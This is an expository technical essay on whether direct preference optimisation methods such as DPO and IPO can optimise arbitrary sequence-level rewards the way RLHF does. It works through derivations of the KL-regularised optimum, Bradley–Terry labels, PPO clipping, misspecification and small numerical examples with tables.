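# Can direct preference optimisation methods optimise arbitrary sequence-level rewards?

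## The training objective, and two ways of pursuing it

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model has picked the better response in each pair. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind ChatGPT. RLHF first turns the choices into a numerical score, then trains the language model to earn a high score. DPO skips the score and trains on the pairs directly, using a loss function like an ordinary classifier's. DPO and the similar methods that followed it are usually called direct alignment methods.

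Choices between responses are only one kind of feedback. A developer may want code that passes its tests, or summaries that stay faithful to their source, and a program can give each response a numerical score. Can a method built for ranked pairs train a model on these scores and get the same result as reinforcement learning? The answer depends a good deal on what "can" means, so we first need to define some terms.

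### Responses, policies and rewards

A language model takes a prompt x and produces a complete response y one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses, π(y|x), which reinforcement-learning researchers call a policy. Fine-tuning normally starts from a model that already follows instructions tolerably well. A frozen copy of that model, called the reference policy π_ref, is used to measure how far training has moved the policy.

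A sequence-level reward R(x, y) is one number for a whole response y to a prompt x. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists this as one of the main differences from textbook reinforcement learning, where an agent acts many times, changes its environment with each action and often receives rewards along the way. In the standard language-model setup, the prompt comes from a dataset and the entire response counts as a single action, which ends the episode.

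The most familiar reward of this kind is a learned preference score, a number that a separate network computes from the prompt and response and that is meant to track how much people would like the response. For code, the reward can be the result of unit tests, small programs that check whether the generated code gives the right outputs. The simplest version is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. For summaries, a classifier can estimate textual entailment, meaning whether the source document implies what the summary states, so that invented details lower the reward. In *Contrastive Policy Gradient*, Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) cite the last two rewards (from earlier work by Le and colleagues and by Roit and colleagues) to argue that preferences are not the only rewards worth optimising. They add that preferences cannot measure everything and are expensive to label.

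### The objective and its optimum

Maximising expected reward with no other constraint tends to go badly, because the policy can wander off to strange responses that happen to score well. The usual remedy is to charge the policy for leaving the reference:

J(π) = E[R(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The expectation averages over prompts from the dataset and responses sampled from the policy. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over those same responses. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as the policy moves probability onto responses that are rare under the reference. Beta is the penalty per unit of divergence, so a smaller beta lets the policy move further from its starting point to increase reward.

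Both terms of J are averages over the policy's own responses, so J is the average of a single quantity, the regularised reward, defined as R(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

This objective has an exact solution, which most of the theory in this field leans on:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x), the normalising constant, is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x, y)/β) over all possible responses y, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. To see that π* is the optimum, solve the formula for the reward, which gives R = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z, and substitute that into J. For a single prompt the result is

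J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimal policy.

A toy problem from Flet-Berliac and colleagues illustrates the formula. It has three possible responses, with rewards of 2.5, 2 and 1, and a reference that gives each the same probability. With beta at 0.5, the optimal policy gives them about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. With beta at 5, the split is 38%, 34% and 28%, close to the reference, and with beta at 0.1, the top response gets over 99%. The optimal policy still gives every response some probability, and a lower beta shifts more of it towards higher rewards.

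The formula gives zero probability to any response that has zero probability under the reference, whatever its finite reward. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change π*, because the resulting factor also appears in Z and cancels, so π* depends on the rewards only through differences between responses to the same prompt.

The formula doesn't give a practical way to compute π*, because the sum in Z runs over every text the model could write, which is far too many to enumerate. Even a developer who knows R and π_ref exactly still needs a training procedure to move a network's weights towards π*. RLHF and direct alignment differ in the procedure they use.

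### The two stages of RLHF

RLHF begins by fitting a reward to human comparisons. People see two responses to a prompt and pick one, and the standard assumption about how they pick is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns a reward difference into a probability, so here too only differences matter. At a difference of zero, each response is equally likely to be preferred. At a difference of 1, the higher-reward response is preferred about 73% of the time, and at a difference of 3, about 95%. The assumption that one number per response can explain every comparison rules out a population that mostly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert treats it as an approximation that often works well, which seems about right.

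The explicit reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the dataset of comparisons, which maximises the probability of the observed choices under Bradley–Terry. The result is an estimate, and often a rough one. The reward model that Flet-Berliac and colleagues trained on comparisons of Reddit summaries gave the human-preferred summary the higher score in 89.1% of the pairs it was trained on and 72.8% of the pairs it was not.

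In the second stage, the developer freezes the reward model, substitutes it for R in the objective J, and maximises J by reinforcement learning, repeatedly sampling responses from the policy, scoring them, and adjusting the policy's weights. Lambert counts three steps because his pipeline starts one step earlier, with teaching the model to follow instructions. When the reward is a unit-test result, there is no reward model to fit, so only the second stage remains.

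### The policy gradient, and why a baseline is harmless

Supervised training averages a loss over a fixed dataset. J is awkward by comparison, because it averages over responses from the policy, so changing the weights changes the data. The way round this is a small identity from calculus, ∇π = π ∇log π, which turns the gradient of an average back into an average:

∇J = E[(R(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))) ∇log π(y|x)], with y sampled from π

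Read from right to left, this is a procedure. Sample a response, find the direction in weight space that would make it more probable, and move in that direction by an amount proportional to its regularised reward. (The regularised reward itself depends on the weights, which ought to add another term, but that term averages to zero for the reason given just below.)

The estimate is very noisy in practice. If all the rewards lie between 90 and 100, every sampled response gets a large push upwards, and the useful information is in the small differences between the pushes. So developers subtract a baseline b from the reward. This is legitimate because

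E[b ∇log π(y|x)] = b Σ ∇π(y|x) = b ∇(Σ π(y|x)) = b ∇1 = 0

where the sums run over all responses. Probabilities always add up to one, so their total has no gradient. Any baseline that does not depend on the particular response leaves the average update where it was, while a good one makes individual updates much less noisy. One popular choice is the mean reward of the other responses sampled for the same prompt. Another is the prediction of a second network, the value network, which estimates the reward to expect from a given point in the text.

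The proof relies on y being sampled from π. Responses sampled from the current version of the model being trained are called on-policy. All other responses are off-policy, including human-written text, the output of other models, and the same model's output from before its last few updates. If the responses come from some other distribution μ, the average of ∇log π is generally not zero, so a baseline can change the expected gradient.

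Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a reward of +1 for every response. There is nothing to learn from such a reward, and the expected on-policy update is zero. The expected off-policy update, however, pulls the policy towards whatever produced the data, exactly as training it to imitate that source would. More generally, they split the expected off-policy update into two parts. One is the covariance between the reward and the gradient direction, which carries the information about what worked. The other, which they call drift, depends on the rewards only through their mean.

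They also trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on an arithmetic puzzle with several reward scales. When the data came from a fixed sampler, training was stable only with rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure. When the sampler was a slightly perturbed copy of the model, refreshed after every step, that same scale was the least stable, and rewards centred on the mean of each group of responses did best. Shifting the reward scale changes neither π* nor the expected on-policy update, yet it determined whether off-policy training worked. This matters for direct alignment methods because they work off-policy by default.

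Strictly on-policy data are rare even in reinforcement learning. Lambert reports that developers commonly take one to four gradient steps on each batch of responses, so any step after the first uses data from a slightly older version of the model. Large systems also generate text on one set of processors while they train on another, and a long coding task can take hours or days, during which the weights change. Even with identical weights, the generation and training software round their arithmetic differently.

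### What importance sampling and PPO buy, and what they cost

The standard correction for off-policy data is importance sampling, which multiplies the contribution of each response sampled from μ by the ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x). Responses that are more likely under the current policy than under μ then count for more, less likely ones count for less, and on average the result is exactly the on-policy gradient.

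Using these ratios has serious drawbacks, however. The ratio for a whole response is a product over its tokens, so small discrepancies compound. If each of 500 tokens is only 5% more probable under π than under μ, the ratio is about 40 billion, and that one response outweighs the rest of the batch. Developers therefore cap the ratios or apply them token by token, but, as Marek and Ryabinin note, bounding them reintroduces bias. Computing the ratio also requires μ(y|x), the probability with which the source produced the response, which is unknown when the source was a person.

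Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the standard algorithm for the second stage of RLHF, is a compromise for data that are only a little old. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to take several gradient steps on each batch, because one step per batch wastes data, but found that repeated steps on the plain policy-gradient loss often produced destructively large updates. For each action (each token, in a language model) PPO takes the ratio ρ between its current probability and its probability when the batch was generated, along with an advantage A, which measures how much better the action turned out than expected. It then maximises the average of

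min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where clip holds the ratio between the two limits and ε is typically 0.2. Suppose an action was good, so A is positive. Training raises its probability until the ratio reaches 1.2, after which the objective goes flat and the gradient for that action vanishes. For a bad action the same thing happens at 0.8. If the policy has moved in the wrong direction the objective stays sloped, so nothing stops training from correcting the mistake. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the clip as an approximation to a trust region, a hard limit on how far one update may move the policy, without the expensive second-order computation that PPO's predecessor needed.

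The clip made a large difference in the original tests. Schulman and colleagues ran variants on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with ε at 0.2, and the best variant with a KL penalty instead of the clip averaged 0.74. With neither, the average was −0.39, worse than random, though a single task pulled it below zero. The same failure applies to language models, but these scores are weak evidence about its size there, because they came from tiny networks controlling simulated bodies.

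PPO takes a lot of computation. It must keep generating new responses, which is slow, and in its usual form it uses four networks: the policy, the reference, the reward model and a value network that may be as large as the policy. Some newer algorithms, such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), drop the value network and use the average reward of a group of responses as the baseline, but they still need new responses. None of these methods helps a developer who has only a fixed file of responses from unknown sources. As Flet-Berliac and colleagues point out, PPO cannot run on such a file because the denominators of its ratios are unknown.

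### Direct alignment

Direct alignment methods are designed to train on that fixed file. DPO and its close relative identity preference optimisation (IPO) take a dataset of pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected response, and treat the problem as supervised learning. For each pair, the loss depends on how much more training has raised the probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one, with both measured relative to the reference policy. DPO's loss keeps falling as this gap widens in favour of the chosen response, whereas IPO's is lowest at a particular finite gap that depends on beta. The policy generates no responses during training, and there is no reward model or value network. The developer can compute the reference policy's probabilities once before training and store them. DPO's loss is derived from the formula for π*, as the next section shows.

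### Three senses of "can optimise an arbitrary reward"

Descriptions of these methods can seem to contradict each other. Lambert writes that they solve the same objective as RLHF. Flet-Berliac and colleagues write that "by design, they cannot optimize for arbitrary reward functions", and offer their own method to do so, a loss that trains on pairs of scored responses. Both statements are defensible, because "can optimise an arbitrary reward" combines three claims that can be true or false independently.

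One question is whether the network can represent π*, meaning that some setting of its weights makes the policy equal to π* for the reward in question. If the policy could be any distribution, the answer would be yes for every finite reward on a finite set of responses, since π* is itself a distribution. A real network has a limited number of weights and may have no setting that gives π* exactly, which statisticians call misspecification. The best available policy is then the one with the highest J among those the network can express, and two methods that produce the same policy in the unrestricted case may produce different ones here.

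Even if a network can express π*, the training set may not determine it. For example, if the reward is the number of unit tests a program passes out of ten, a ranking shows that a program passing all ten beats another, but not whether the other passed nine or none. A format with one chosen and one rejected response also can't record a tie between two programs that pass every test. Reinforcement learning with access to the tests can compute the actual reward for any response the policy produces, but it gets no information about good responses that the policy never samples.

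The remaining claim is about the optimiser. Even if the loss has its minimum at exactly the right policy and the data determine that policy, training may stop short of it or end at a different one, because the gradients are noisy, the steps are finite and training starts from the reference policy. This also applies to RLHF. PPO's clipping deliberately distorts the gradient for stability, and no theorem guarantees that a large network trained this way reaches π*.

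The following sections test each claim separately, first with derivations and proofs for representation and data, then with experiments. The most informative experiments are those where the researchers chose the true reward and could check how much of it each method obtained.

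## Derivations for an unrestricted policy: what rankings can and cannot convey

Suppose the policy could assign any probabilities to the possible responses, as if it were a table with one freely adjustable number per response. No real network works like this, but the assumption rules out network size as a cause of failure, so any remaining failure must come from the labels or the loss.

### From the optimal policy to DPO's loss

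Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the formula for the optimal policy, solved for the reward:

R(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z, but Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards. For two responses to the same prompt, the β log Z(x) terms cancel:

R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂) = β log(π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x))

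Applying the logistic function σ to both sides gives the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂. The right-hand side contains only the optimal and reference policies, so a developer with both could predict human choices without knowing the reward or summing over every possible text.

Of course, nobody has π* before training. DPO puts the trainable policy π in its place and looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. For a pair with chosen response y_w and rejected response y_l, let h be the amount by which training has widened the gap between their log-probabilities:

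h = log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))

The DPO loss for the pair is then

L_DPO = −log σ(βh)

This is the loss for fitting an explicit reward model, with β log(π/π_ref) where the reward model's score would go.

Its gradient is

∇L_DPO = −β σ(−βh) [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)]

Gradient descent therefore pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down, by an amount that depends on σ(−βh). This factor is 0.5 at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference and so h is zero. It falls to about 0.05 once βh reaches 3 and approaches 1 for pairs that the policy orders badly wrong, so those pairs get the most weight. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting could cause the language model to degenerate.

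The loss depends on the two responses only through h. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that h can grow while both responses lose probability, and that a chosen response that was very unlikely under the reference policy can remain less probable than the rejected one.

### The implicit reward can match any reward

Any policy π has an implicit reward, defined as β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), whether or not DPO produced the policy. Which rewards can take this form?

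Rafailov and colleagues place two rewards in the same equivalence class if their difference depends only on the prompt. Rewards in the same class don't need to be told apart, because Bradley–Terry probabilities and the optimal policy depend only on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. They then prove that every class contains exactly one implicit reward, provided that β is positive and the reference gives every response nonzero probability.

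The proof starts by subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward R. This term depends only on the prompt, so the result stays in the same class. By the formula above, it equals β log(π*/π_ref), the implicit reward of the optimal policy. No other policy's implicit reward is in the class. If two policies had implicit rewards that differed by some f(x), one policy would equal the other multiplied by exp(f(x)/β). Since the probabilities of both sum to one, f(x) must be zero.

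The implicit reward leaves out β log Z, as the three responses from the previous section illustrate. Their rewards are 2.5, 2 and 1. With β at 0.5 and a uniform reference, β log Z is 2.125, so the optimal policy's implicit rewards are 0.375, −0.125 and −1.125. The differences between consecutive responses are still 0.5 and 1. The missing 2.125 is the highest value of the objective J that any policy can reach on this prompt, but it is irrelevant to choosing among the responses.

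So with an unrestricted policy, representation does not prevent DPO from optimising a finite reward. It can with a limited policy, since, as *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) notes, the implicit rewards of a parametric policy make up only a strict subset of all rewards. Any obstacle in the unrestricted case must be in the training data.

### Rankings give the sign of a difference, noise gives its size

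The rewards (2.5, 2, 1) and (2.5, 2.49, 1) rank the same three responses in the same order. If the higher score wins every comparison, both rewards produce the same dataset, so any method that uses only the labels must return the same policy for both. But at a beta of 0.5, the optimal policies are about (0.71, 0.26, 0.04) for the first reward and (0.49, 0.48, 0.02) for the second. No loss function based only on these labels can therefore give the optimal policy in both cases.

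This argument applies equally to a reward model fitted to those labels, so RLHF in its usual form has the same problem.

The optimal policy depends on the sizes of the reward differences because the KL penalty requires a trade-off between extra reward and departure from the reference. Without the penalty, the best policy would always give the top response, and the order alone would identify it.

Oddly enough, annotators' mistakes can supply the missing sizes. Suppose people choose according to Bradley–Terry. With rewards of 2.5 and 2, they pick the better response about 62% of the time, and with rewards of 2.5 and 2.49, barely more than half the time. Let p be the fraction of people who prefer y₁ to y₂, and let h now be the gap in favour of y₁. Averaged over many labels for this pair, the derivative of DPO's loss with respect to h is

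−β(p − σ(βh))

The expected gradient of the DPO loss is zero when σ(βh) = p, where βh is the implicit reward difference between y₁ and y₂, and p is the probability that y₁ is preferred. Under Bradley–Terry, this means that βh equals the true reward difference, R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂). Each label for the weaker response slightly reduces the implicit difference, and at this point these reductions balance the increases from labels for the stronger response.

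In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a more general result of this kind for sequential decision problems. Comparisons with Boltzmann noise, which has the same form as Bradley–Terry, contain information about the size of reward differences, while noiseless comparisons give only the order of the rewards. They stress that this relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on infinite data, both of which are somewhat doubtful assumptions.

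If annotators choose y₁ over y₂ with probability σ((R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂))/s), where s measures how noisy their choices are, the labels determine only the ratio of the reward difference to s. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) observes that multiplying the rewards and s by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) derives the consequence that the beta in DPO's loss corresponds to the KL weight divided by s. A developer who trains with a beta of 0.1 on labels with s = 3 is therefore aiming at the optimum for a KL weight of 0.3.

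Using one wrong value of s for the whole dataset matters little, since developers tune beta anyway. But if s varies from prompt to prompt, as Khorasani and colleagues suspect it does when some prompts are unclear, no single beta can correct the error. The shape of the curve that turns reward differences into choice probabilities also matters. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) varied only this curve in a synthetic test with known rewards, and DPO performed worse as the curve moved away from the logistic one.

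Real preference datasets are finite, and Khorasani and colleagues note that they often contain only one comparison per prompt. Separating true preference rates of 62% and 73% by two standard errors takes roughly 80 comparisons of the same pair. These rates correspond to reward differences of 0.5 and 1. A network can pool evidence across similar prompts, but an unrestricted policy treats each prompt separately and would need the repeated comparisons.

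### When the higher score always wins

The most natural way to use DPO with a scoring program is to mark the higher-scoring response in each pair as chosen. Rafailov and colleagues did this in their test of sentiment control. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 film review openings, formed all six pairs for each opening, and used a sentiment classifier's scores to label the chosen response in each pair.

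Such labels contain no mistakes, so p is 1 for every pair, and the derivative of the loss with respect to h is −βσ(−βh). This is negative at every finite h, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and in the limit the rejected response has zero probability. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, emphasise that this happens at any value of beta, so the KL penalty has no effect. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024), which proposes fitting reward differences directly, derives the same infinite gap.

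Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed this on a toy problem with three responses. Their dataset contained each pair once, with A preferred to B, B to C, and A to C. They trained a policy with three parameters for 18,000 steps and ran each setting ten times. DPO converged to giving A all the probability for every beta they tried.

This can still happen with noisy annotators when there are few labels. If 80% of people prefer one response, three independent annotators will all pick it 51% of the time. If the dataset contains nothing else about that pair, the preference looks certain, and the best fit for an unrestricted policy is again an infinite gap.

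In practice training stops after a finite number of steps, so the gap stays finite. Kruzhilov models this by assuming that progress on a pair effectively ends once the gradient with respect to h falls below some tolerance c, which gives

βh = log(β/c − 1)

for beta above 2c. With beta at 0.1 and c at 0.001, the implicit reward difference stops at about 4.6. The true reward difference does not appear in the formula, so the pair ends up there whether its scores differ by 0.01 or by 10. What the formula does contain is the tolerance, which stands for the learning rate, the length of training and the noise in the gradients.

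The same model predicts that a very small beta keeps the policy close to the reference, because beta also multiplies the gradient. The usual reading of beta as a penalty weight predicts the opposite. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a public preference dataset with plain gradient descent and a fixed learning rate. At a beta of 0.0005, the policy hardly moved. The KL divergence from the reference reached 0.83 per token at a beta of 0.002, then fell to 0.54 at 0.01. Adaptive optimisers, which most developers use, partly hide the effect, so the exact turning point means little outside that set-up. But the experiment shows how much the result of DPO can depend on the training schedule.

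One simple fix is to assume that each label is wrong with some small probability ε. Kruzhilov lists this variant as cDPO, and its gradient is zero at βh = log((1 − ε)/ε), which is about 2.2 when ε is 0.1. This makes the gap finite and independent of when training stops, but the gap is the same for every pair, so it still doesn't reflect the size of the reward difference. To include that size, a developer would have to set each pair's label probability from the scores, and the method would then no longer be training on rankings.

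Reward models have the same problem with error-free labels, yet RLHF seems to suffer less from it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that this is because developers underfit their reward models, partly on purpose through regularisation. The scores then stay moderate, so the KL penalty can still restrain the policy. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit. This explanation is plausible, and it implies that RLHF's advantage comes from imperfect fitting and would disappear if an unrestricted reward model were fully fitted to the labels.

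### IPO replaces the reward with a win rate

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the infinite gap to the quantity that DPO maximises. They write a general objective in which the policy's response y competes with a response y′ from a fixed distribution μ, the one that produced the dataset:

E[Ψ(P(y preferred to y′))] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If Ψ is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the first term equals the expected reward minus a constant, so the objective becomes that of RLHF and DPO. But log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a win probability from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, nearly six times as much as raising it from 50% to 60%.

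IPO uses the identity function, so it maximises the win probability itself. Write w(y) for the average probability that y beats a response from μ. IPO's objective is then the familiar KL-regularised one with w in place of R. Making the same substitution in the formula for π* and taking logarithms for two responses gives the gap that the policy should have:

h(y, y′) = (w(y) − w(y′))/β

One could fit this by least squares, except that nobody observes w. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the observed label can stand in for the difference in win rates. If I is 1 when y wins and 0 when it loses, then minimising the average of (h(y, y′) − I/β)² gives the same policy, as long as μ produces both responses independently. Each recorded comparison enters the average twice, once as (chosen, rejected) with I = 1 and once as (rejected, chosen) with I = 0. Swapping the responses flips the sign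 of h, so the two terms average to

½[(h − 1/β)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2β))² + a constant

IPO's loss gives h a target of 1/(2β) for every pair, which is a difference of one half in implicit reward. When the same pair appears with opposite labels, the targets have opposite signs and the fitted value lies between them.

IPO's fixed target keeps the KL penalty effective. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and one is always preferred, DPO puts all the probability on the preferred response at any β. IPO gives it a probability of σ(1/(2β)), which is 99% at a β of 0.1, 62% at 1 and 52% at 5.

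A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so IPO treats two responses as at most one unit of reward apart, even if their rewards under R differ by 20 units. The win rate w also depends on the other responses in the dataset, so adding many weak ones changes w even though R stays the same. IPO therefore optimises a sequence-level reward with a well-behaved loss, but that reward is generally not the one the developer started with.

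### A worked example

The three responses with rewards (2.5, 2, 1) are enough to compare these methods exactly. We keep beta at 0.5 and the reference uniform, and sample the dataset's pairs from the same uniform distribution. We assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so each method reaches the limit of its own loss.

When labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, DPO's implicit reward differences converge to 0.5 and 1, and it recovers the optimal policy. With hard labels, where the response with the higher reward is always preferred, DPO puts all probability on the first response.

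For IPO, the Bradley–Terry probability that the first response beats the second is σ(0.5) = 0.62, that the first beats the third is σ(1.5) = 0.82, and that the second beats the third is σ(1) = 0.73. If a response's match against itself counts as one half, the win rates are 0.647, 0.536 and 0.317. Dividing these by 0.5, exponentiating and normalising gives a policy of about (0.43, 0.35, 0.22). With hard labels, the win rates become 0.833, 0.5 and 0.167.

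| Method and labels | Policy | Expected reward | KL from reference | J | Shortfall in J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum | (0.71, 0.26, 0.04) | 2.318 | 0.385 | 2.125 | 0 |
| DPO, Bradley–Terry labels | (0.71, 0.26, 0.04) | 2.318 | 0.385 | 2.125 | 0 |
| DPO, hard labels | (1, 0, 0) | 2.500 | 1.099 | 1.951 | 0.17 |
| IPO, Bradley–Terry labels | (0.43, 0.35, 0.22) | 1.993 | 0.034 | 1.976 | 0.15 |
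| IPO, hard labels | (0.56, 0.29, 0.15) | 2.133 | 0.133 | 2.066 | 0.06 |
| No training | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 1.833 | 0 | 1.833 | 0.29 |

DPO with hard labels reaches the highest possible reward but moves so far from the reference that its KL penalty is too large, while IPO stays too close to the reference. DPO with hard labels achieves about 40% of the available improvement in J over no training, and IPO with Bradley–Terry labels achieves about 49%.

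IPO can still do well on this problem with a smaller beta, which makes up for most of the difference between the range of its win rates and the wider range of the rewards. If the beta in IPO's loss is set to 0.11 and the result is judged by the original J, IPO with Bradley–Terry labels lands almost exactly on the optimum. Even with hard labels, a beta of about 0.26 brings the shortfall below 0.01. Changing beta doesn't help DPO with hard labels, since its limit is the same at every beta. However, a developer needs some way to measure J to find the right beta for IPO, and anyone who can measure J already has access to the scores.

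Retuning works this well because the rewards are close together, and the logistic curve is nearly straight over small differences. If the rewards were (10, 5, 4), the gap between the first and second responses would be five times the gap between the second and third, but in IPO's win rates it would be only 2.7 times as large. Changing beta scales both gaps by the same factor, so no value of beta can restore the right proportions. IPO also missed the optimum when Flet-Berliac and colleagues used the original three rewards with data consisting mostly of the worst response.

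The example also makes DPO's collapse look less harmful than it could be in a language model. With three equally likely responses, moving all the probability to one of them incurs a KL penalty of at most β log 3, or 0.55. A real response of a hundred tokens might have a log-probability of −100 under the reference, and giving it all the probability would incur a penalty of 50 at the same beta. The 0.17 in the table therefore doesn't indicate how large the loss would be in a language model. Training would normally stop long before a complete collapse, so the real figure is hard to guess.

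### Preferences that go round in a circle

Everything so far assumes that some reward underlies the choices. Suppose instead that a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each person is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No scoring that gives each response one number can reproduce these preferences. According to Wills and colleagues, such a scoring exists exactly when the log-odds of the preferences add up to zero around every triangle of responses. Here they add up to about 2.1. Preferences can also fail this test without a cycle. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, Bradley–Terry requires A to beat C 88% of the time, so a true figure of 80% would violate it. A larger network does not remove this limit, which comes from using a single score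 and also applies to reward-model RLHF. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy even when Bradley–Terry is false, as long as the best-fitting reward is finite. For the A, B, C cycle, with all pairs equally common, that reward is the same for all three responses, so both methods leave the reference policy unchanged.

IPO's objective doesn't rely on Bradley–Terry, but IPO still reduces each response to one number, its win rate, so it can't preserve a cycle either. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested both methods on an example where three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats each of them 75% of the time. At a beta of 0.1, IPO favoured the fourth response, while DPO favoured one from the cycle that beat another 99% of the time. This is a little puzzling because, if every pair is equally common, the best Bradley–Terry fit orders responses by overall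 win rate, which puts the fourth response first for DPO too. Uneven sampling or unfinished training could explain the discrepancy. None of this affects rewards from a scoring program, since comparisons made from one fixed set of scores cannot form a cycle.

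## Proofs for a limited policy: when the implicit reward cannot fit the true one

DPO can match any finite reward if the policy is unrestricted, because training can then change the probability of one response without changing the odds between any others. But a language model computes the probability of every response from the same weights, so a gradient step that makes one response more likely also shifts the probabilities of many similar ones.

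A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different responses of 100 tokens, and a reward could give each one a different number. The implicit rewards of a model with 8 billion weights, β log(π/π_ref), form a surface with at most 8 billion dimensions inside this 10⁵⁰⁰-dimensional space, so the model can exactly represent almost none of the conceivable rewards. The rewards developers care about are much more regular than a random table of numbers, so a large network may get close to many of them. But some error usually remains, and DPO and RLHF can handle it very differently.

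### DPO as a weighted projection

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee work out what DPO does with a reward it can't express in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. They assume that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and that there are enough of them for sampling noise to disappear. For two responses y and y′, let P be the true probability that y wins, σ(R(x, y) − R(x, y′)), and let Q be the same expression with the policy's implicit reward in place of R. Minimising DPO's loss is then equivalent to minimising

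Σ n(y, y′) d(P ‖ Q), where d(P ‖ Q) = P log(P/Q) + (1 − P) log((1 − P)/(1 − Q))

The sum runs over pairs of responses, and n(y, y′) is the number of times annotators compared that pair. The function d is the KL divergence between two biased coins, and it is zero only when P equals Q.

If some setting of the weights expresses R (up to a constant for each prompt), every term can reach zero at once, and the counts n make no difference. Otherwise, a better fit on one pair means a worse fit on another, and the counts determine how DPO trades them off. Geometrically, DPO projects the true reward onto the surface of implicit rewards, and the counts determine which point is nearest.

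The KL-regularised objective J weights responses by how often the policy produces them. It does not contain the counts n, which depend on how someone happened to collect the data.

### Unlimited clean data can lower the average reward

Gopalan and colleagues illustrate the problem with three responses whose rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so each response has a probability of one third and the average reward is 1. Raising θ makes the first response more likely and the second less likely, and lowering it does the opposite. The second response has the highest reward, so θ should be negative.

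Up to a constant, the implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0. Comparisons between the first and third responses fit best at βθ = 1, those between the second and third at βθ = −2, and those between the first and second at βθ = −0.5, so no single value of βθ fits all three pairs.

Suppose annotators compare the first and third responses 50 times and each of the other pairs five times, with wins in exactly the Bradley–Terry proportions. DPO then gives βθ = 0.40, which has the wrong sign because the most common comparison outweighs the others. The probability of the best response falls from 33% to 21%, and the average reward falls from 1 to about 0.9. If annotators instead compare each pair ten times, βθ is −0.43 and the average reward rises to 1.17.

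These are the results with beta at 1, along with those of AuxDPO, the correction that Gopalan and colleagues propose:

| Policy | θ | Probabilities | Average reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, counts 50, 5 and 5 | 0.40 | (0.47, 0.21, 0.32) | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| DPO, counts 10, 10 and 10 | −0.43 | (0.21, 0.48, 0.31) | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| AuxDPO, either set of counts | −0.50 | (0.19, 0.51, 0.31) | 1.20 | 1.12 |
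| Best θ for J | −1.00 | (0.09, 0.67, 0.24) | 1.42 | 1.15 |
| Unrestricted optimum | none | (0.24, 0.67, 0.09) | 1.58 | 1.31 |

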